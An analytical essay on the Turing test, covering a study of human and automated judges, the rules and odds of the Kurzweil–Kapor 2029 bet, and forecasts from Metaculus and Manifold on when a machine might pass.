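That study, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is also relevant to French's and Kapor's claim that a machine without a human life would give itself away. Antipov (2026) describes it for a Russian technology news site in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*. Researchers from Harvard, MIT, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere collected answers from 636 volunteers and 37 AI models on six tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and ten automated judges tried to tell which answers came from machines.

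Some tasks involved words, and others required vision. The table gives the share of machine answers that people correctly identified as a machine's.

| Task | Machine answers people identified |
|---|---|
| Written conversation | 47% |
| Describing a photograph | 46% |
| Recognising objects | 63% |
| Naming a photograph's main colour | 61% |
| Moving the eyes across a picture | 50% |

These figures mean little without the results for human answers. In written conversation, judges recognised 66% of the human messages. They would be right about 57% of the time if half of all messages came from machines, which is only slightly better than guessing. The figures for photographs are almost the same. When judges read whole conversations, they judged 64% of the conversations between two people to be human and 57% of those between two machines, a difference that could be due to chance.

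Word association, the sixth task, comes closest to the questions French wanted judges to ask. The researchers gave all six tasks to GPT-4o without task-specific training. Its results ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 means that human and machine answers can be told apart only by guessing. Its word associations must therefore have been nearly indistinguishable from human ones.

French, though, wanted judges to compare the answers with those of volunteers rather than rely on their own impressions. The automated judges, which were simple programs, worked in a roughly similar way because they had learned statistical patterns from earlier answers. They did better than people on most tasks. In object recognition, they identified 72% of the machine answers and 90% of the human ones. For eye movements, the figures were 80% and 79%, whereas people had identified only half of the machine's.

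So French was partly right, at least about the models in this study. Human perception leaves traces that a machine may fail to copy, and a judge with enough data can find them. But people did not notice most of these traces just by looking. Few of us know what our own eye movements look like, so having a body doesn't help us much in recognising a fake. French's argument also depends on the traces appearing in typed answers, since a judge in a Turing test can't record a partner's eye movements.

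The results changed when judges could ask their own questions. In a small test on a phone app, people talked to a human and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and identified both correctly in all ten conversations. They asked about family, feelings and personal experience, as Kapor might have advised. However, Antipov reports that the model's refusals to answer certain questions sometimes revealed it, and that typing speed and message length were further clues.

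Such refusals come from the way companies train their products, and a model could stop making them without having a childhood or a body. The researchers repeated the test with another language model, Llama 3 70B, after switching off its safety restrictions. In 188 tests with 28 people, the judges no longer got every answer right. The first result is therefore only weak evidence that questions about life expose a machine because it lacks lived experience.

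Questions about life have also done badly against better-prepared machines. Jones and Bergen think asking about human experience fails because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. In the Finnish test, verdicts based on evidence of a body and physical surroundings scored zero, though there were only 14. Memories, feelings and tastes gave judges a small advantage. These results don't fit the claim in *Peeking behind the screen* that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human could pass, unless French would reject tests with ordinary judges.

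The best evidence for Kapor is a test among rock climbers that Segersven and Arminen published in 2025 and that Segersven and Henttonen cite. In it, the model was unconvincing about fear and training. Climbers recognise a false account of fear on a rock face because they have felt that fear, while most people could judge only whether the account sounded plausible.

This may be a lasting weakness or only a limit of the model and prompt in that test. A shortage of text can't easily explain it, because climbers write a good deal about fear. The comparison still suggests how to choose judges who are harder to fool. Jones and Bergen's students, who at least shared a campus with their human witnesses, did better than the online participants. A judge and a witness who had both spent years climbing, nursing or fishing would have far more to ask each other about.

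## The two-hour bet and the odds of a pass now

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor requires a far more demanding test than any a machine has passed so far. Three chosen judges spend two hours with each partner, and the machine competes with three people instead of one.

The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, an American charity that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet through its service Long Bets, which allows only even odds and no partial wins. Someone has reason to accept an even bet whether they are 51% or 99% sure of winning, so the wager alone doesn't show how confident either man was. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the service invests the stakes and takes half of the growth, so the winner's charity may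 receive much more than $20,000.

### Twenty-four hours of questions

Under the rules on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, a committee of three is in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who can represent a middle position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human witnesses, whom the judges should not know personally or by reputation.

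Each of the three judges interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. The people involved may not use machine intelligence to enhance their own, and the machine may not contain living nerve cells.

Afterwards, each judge marks every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the machine has to meet two conditions:

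- at least two of the three judges mark it as human;
- its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the three human witnesses.

The rules do not require expert judges. Kapor and Kurzweil both assumed a capable judge in their arguments, but the committee only has to use "its best judgment" in choosing judges. If the two sides disagree about whether to invite someone who studies the mistakes of language models, the committee's third member may have to decide. That decision could settle the bet, because lay judges have done no better than chance against the best models in 15-minute games.

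### What a perfect imitator would score

If each judge independently takes the machine for human with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The first term covers the three ways of fooling exactly two judges, and the second covers fooling all three. The machine meets the first condition 50% of the time when p is 50%, and 82% of the time when p is 73%, GPT-4.5's win rate in the five-minute games. The 82% figure is not a forecast for the bet, because the judges in those games had only five minutes and chose between two partners.

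A machine that nobody can tell from a person could do better than 50% in this test. If the judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, and each marks one, they will mark a perfect imitator only a quarter of the time. Its p is then 75%, and it fools at least two judges 84% of the time. The published rules don't specify what the judges will know or how many candidates they may mark as machines, so the committee has to decide these points too.

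The formula also assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent, although all three interview the same machine. If the machine has a weakness that any careful questioner would find, it will probably fail with all of them.

The ranking is a harder condition. In this invented example, all three judges think that Cal is the machine.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
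| Ann | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine has fooled every judge, but it fails because it ranks above only one of the three people, with Ann and Ben judged more convincing.

A machine that imitated people perfectly would be as likely as each human witness to finish in the top two of four, so without ties it would meet the ranking condition half the time. Ties count in the machine's favour, which raises its chance to 56%. Three judges can rank four candidates in 24³ = 13,824 ways, and the machine meets the condition in 7,776 of them.

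If each judge marks the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the first condition makes no difference. A machine that fails it was ranked last by at least two judges, so its median rank is 1. No other candidate can also have a median of 1, so the machine fails the ranking condition too. A machine that nobody can distinguish from a person would therefore pass 56% of the time, and Kapor's side would win the other 44%.

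Kurzweil's best hope is a machine that judges find more human than the real people, as happened with GPT-4.5 in the short games. But under the rules, the human witnesses are instructed to respond in as human a way as possible, and one who takes that seriously for six hours will be much harder to beat than a bored student.

### Several trials and several sessions

The 24 hours of interviews make up a single trial. The rules require at least three trials in a session but include no method for combining the results. A perfect imitator with a 56% chance of passing each of three independent trials would have very different odds of passing overall, depending on the method used.

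| Trials the machine must pass | Chance of passing the session |
|---|---|
| at least one of three | 92% |
| at least two of three | 59% |
| all three | 18% |

A commenter on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, thought the committee might want more data than three judges' verdicts. More trials alone don't settle which row applies. Kurzweil's committee member has a reason to argue for the first row, and Kapor's for the last.

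Kurzweil can also have more than one session. He, another committee member or the foundation may call one before 2029, although a committee member who does so has to find the money. The foundation need not hold more than two of these early sessions, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. A pass in any session wins him the bet. With three sessions and an independent 50% chance in each, he would win with probability

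1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5%.

That is too generous if the 50% reflects ignorance instead of luck. Suppose judges with two hours either always expose the best language models or never do, and nobody knows which. The chance of a pass in the first session is 50%, but if the machine fails, an identical machine will also fail the next two. Three sessions then give no better chance of a pass than one. In practice the chance would probably be somewhat better, since engineers could fix what the first judges noticed and would have newer models to work with, but the next judges could also learn from the first transcripts.

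### Who would enter a machine

Even if a language model could pass, somebody has to build a version designed to do so. An unmodified chatbot would almost certainly fail, because companies generally train chatbots to admit that they are machines when someone sincerely asks. The entry would need to claim to have lived a human life, keep its story consistent and hide most of its knowledge.

Kurzweil acknowledged part of this difficulty in Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), where he pointed out that the human witnesses can draw on their own lives, while the machine has to invent a life. He thought most people could not invent a completely convincing and consistent history, though some novelists can.

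Two hours give a judge many chances to find a contradiction. Each partner would send about 88 replies in that time at the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The bet's judges might get nearly twice as many, because they interview one candidate at a time. If a single slip exposes the machine, it must slip less than about once in 800 replies to have a 90% chance of sending 88 without a slip. Human witnesses slip too, so the real standard is probably less strict.

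A machine may find it hard to hide how much it knows. A judge could ask for a translation into Hungarian, a diagnosis of a rash and a proof in geometry, and few people could manage all three. A machine that answers them all well reveals that it isn't human, while one that claims to know nothing is dull to talk to for two hours and may rank poorly. It needs the uneven knowledge of a particular person, such as a nurse who knows about rashes but has forgotten her geometry.

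One trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when a machine will be able to pass a high-quality test, recalled an argument that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he won because the machine was too clever to seem human. The trader disagreed because Kapor's 2002 statement is about how hard it is to imitate a person, not how hard it is to be intelligent. The trader seems right, since Kurzweil himself expected a machine at human level to go far beyond it almost at once, and the rules don't exempt such a machine from having to seem human.

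The same trader went too far in claiming that "no one will ever train an AI to lie to the extent required", which would practically guarantee that Kurzweil loses. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 and LLaMa played a human character when prompted to, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain LLaMa, since Meta lets people download it. A small team could therefore enter a machine without a major company's help, though it might have to use a weaker model than the best one available. Nobody knows whether a prompt is enough for two hours.

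Disclosure laws are probably a minor obstacle to a pass. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Judges in a Turing test know that one of their partners is a machine, so they can agree to be deceived about which one. But such laws give companies one more reason not to develop products that pose as people.

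Companies also have little to gain from passing the test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, describes it as "largely abandoned as a formal AI benchmark years ago". A pass would bring publicity, but a company might not want to advertise that its product can deceive an expert for two hours.

Money is unlikely to be what stops anyone. Three trials take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the human witnesses' time. At an assumed $100 an hour, their wages would be

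(72 + 54) × $100 = $12,600,

which is less than the stakes, although equipment and supervision would add to it.

A forecast for the bet therefore has to combine several probabilities. Someone might give a 95% chance that the committee holds a proper session by the end of 2029, an 80% chance that somebody then enters a machine built for the purpose, and a 75% chance that this machine passes. Her forecast is

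0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.57, or 57%.

She is fairly confident at every step, yet her final estimate is not far above 50%. Even if she were certain the machine would pass, she would reach only 76%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone can be very impressed by language models and still hesitate to back Kurzweil.

The bet could also end without a test. Manifold's traders thought that Kapor might concede if he came to believe machines were good enough, or that Kurzweil might if nobody would build a machine that lies well enough to pass. Kurzweil had not conceded by late July 2014, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In a later talk, transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he still expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. That forecast could come true without any machine taking the test.

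### Forecasts that disagree

In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters whether a machine will pass under the bet's rules. In October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people was an 85% chance of a pass. That month, the 175 people who had answered the site's question about a "long, informed, adversarial" test gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for the first pass.

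The forecasters' median date is May 2029, which means they give a 50% chance of a pass by then, and they give a 75% chance by October 2033. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the chance of a pass before 2030 is about 54%.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. A two-hour interview is long, and the bet's judges are supposed to unmask the machine while the human witnesses try to seem human, which is what Metaculus means by "adversarial". "Informed" presumably adds that the people taking part know how such machines work and where they fail. If the committee chooses judges and witnesses like that, a machine that wins the bet for Kurzweil will also have passed the other test. The two forecasts are therefore consistent only if there is at least an

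85% − 54% = 31%

chance that a machine will win the bet without anyone having passed the informed test by then. The committee might choose lay judges, but 31% seems a lot for that, especially as Kapor's side has a say.

A simple explanation for the gap is that different people answered the two questions and did not have to agree. The planned session in 2029 does not explain it. The session makes a pass in the bet more likely, but if the judges are well informed, it makes a pass in the other test equally likely.

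Manifold's traders were much less confident about the bet than Metaculus' forecasters. Manifold's main market on the bet stood at 58% in April 2025 and, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, at 52% in November. Another market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025. It resolves only on the foundation's announcement, so no other Turing test counts.

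These lower figures seem easier to defend than 85%. To get 85% by multiplying three equal probabilities, a forecaster needs each to be about 95%. That means being almost certain that the committee will hold the test, that somebody will enter a suitable machine, and that the machine will beat at least two of three people who are trying to seem human. If a concession counts, the chance that Kapor will concede could justify a slightly higher figure.

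### Why the date slipped

Metaculus' date for the long test moved later during 2025, even though machines were getting better at short ones.

| Date of the forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 23 May 2026 | 4 December 2028 | 19 August 2033 |
| October 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 |

The dates moved later even though Jones and Bergen released the results of their five-minute three-party games in March, between these two forecasts. Metaculus gives no reason for the change, but the passing of time may explain most of it. The early date moved by more than five months and the late one by only about two, which tends to happen when people had given some chance to an early pass and it doesn't come.

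Take a forecaster who agreed with all three dates in February and gave a 5% chance to a pass in the next eight months. By October that 5% is gone and 95% remains. Her new median falls when half of the remainder has been used up, which on her old scale is

5% + 95% / 2 = 52.5%.

Between December 2028 and August 2033 her old forecast rose by about 5 points a year, so gaining the extra 2.5 points takes about half a year. Her median moves to the middle of 2029, although she has learned nothing discouraging about machines. The forecasters' actual median moved by about five months. They may also have become slightly more hopeful about the technology, but not enough to offset the lost time.

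Some traders on Manifold took the five-minute results as good news, and one called them strong evidence that machines could already pass the full test or would very soon. Another, who had played the game online, found the judges "not exactly smart" and argued that judges who pick the machine more than half the time would do better to toss a coin. A third trader found the result useful but rated the experiment at the low end of the quality scale. In that trader's view, a high-quality test would have AI experts as judges, scientists with doctorates as human witnesses, and hours for each interview.

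By late 2026 the 2025 forecasts may be too cautious. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in February 2033. By October, their forecast had moved more than two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. That question requires the system to pass an adversarial Turing test, among other conditions, so people who give a 50% chance to all the conditions being met by November 2030 should give at least 50% to the Turing test by then. Forecasters who have brought the general date forward would probably also bring forward the date for the long test. An earlier forecast still wouldn't ensure that anybody enters a machine in the bet, or that it wins before 2030.

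Forecasts from before ChatGPT were far more cautious. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants predicted when a single system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 2046 for experts. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The other three conditions may have made the dates later, so the dates do not show how hard participants thought the Turing test was on its own.

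### A poor thing to forecast

Some forecasters think the adversarial Turing test is the wrong thing to forecast. They want to know when AI will transform the economy or become dangerous, and a pass may come much too late to help. Judges might still find some odd way to recognise a machine years after machines had taken over most office work. A machine might also pass but have little economic effect, because it costs too much to run or regulators restrict it. These critics would rather forecast economic growth or the world's energy use, which statisticians measure every year.

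A machine that answers truthfully when the judge asks what it is will fail, however intelligent it is. A failure in the bet could therefore mean that the machine was too weak, too truthful or too obviously clever, and the result alone wouldn't show which.

These are good reasons not to measure progress in AI with the test. They matter less to someone asking whether the old prediction will come true, since it was about passing as human. The more serious difficulty for that person is knowing when a machine has passed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people believe language models have already passed the Turing test and others believe they have not. Both sides can read the same experiments and disagree about what counts as a pass.

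Many forecasts also predict when a capable machine will exist, which nobody can observe without running the test. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that by 2030 someone would develop a system that could pass against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Manifold's *AGI When?* also resolves to the year a capable machine exists. One of its traders asked how anyone could know that current AI would not already pass, and another replied that he didn't think anyone had planned any tests.

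Manifold's headline figure for that market makes the forecast look more precise than it is. It is an average year, not a median, and traders treat the last option, 2049, as standing for every later year as well. If they put a 60% chance on 2029 and 40% on 2049, the median is 2029, but the average is

0.6 × 2029 + 0.4 × 2049 = 2037.

One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 while the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already added up to 62%.

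The average forecast on Manifold for when a machine would pass moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 by May 2026. Language models improved during those months, so it is hard to see why a pass would have become so much further off. The traders may have been betting on how Manifold would settle a question about a test that nobody had arranged, rather than on when a machine would pass.
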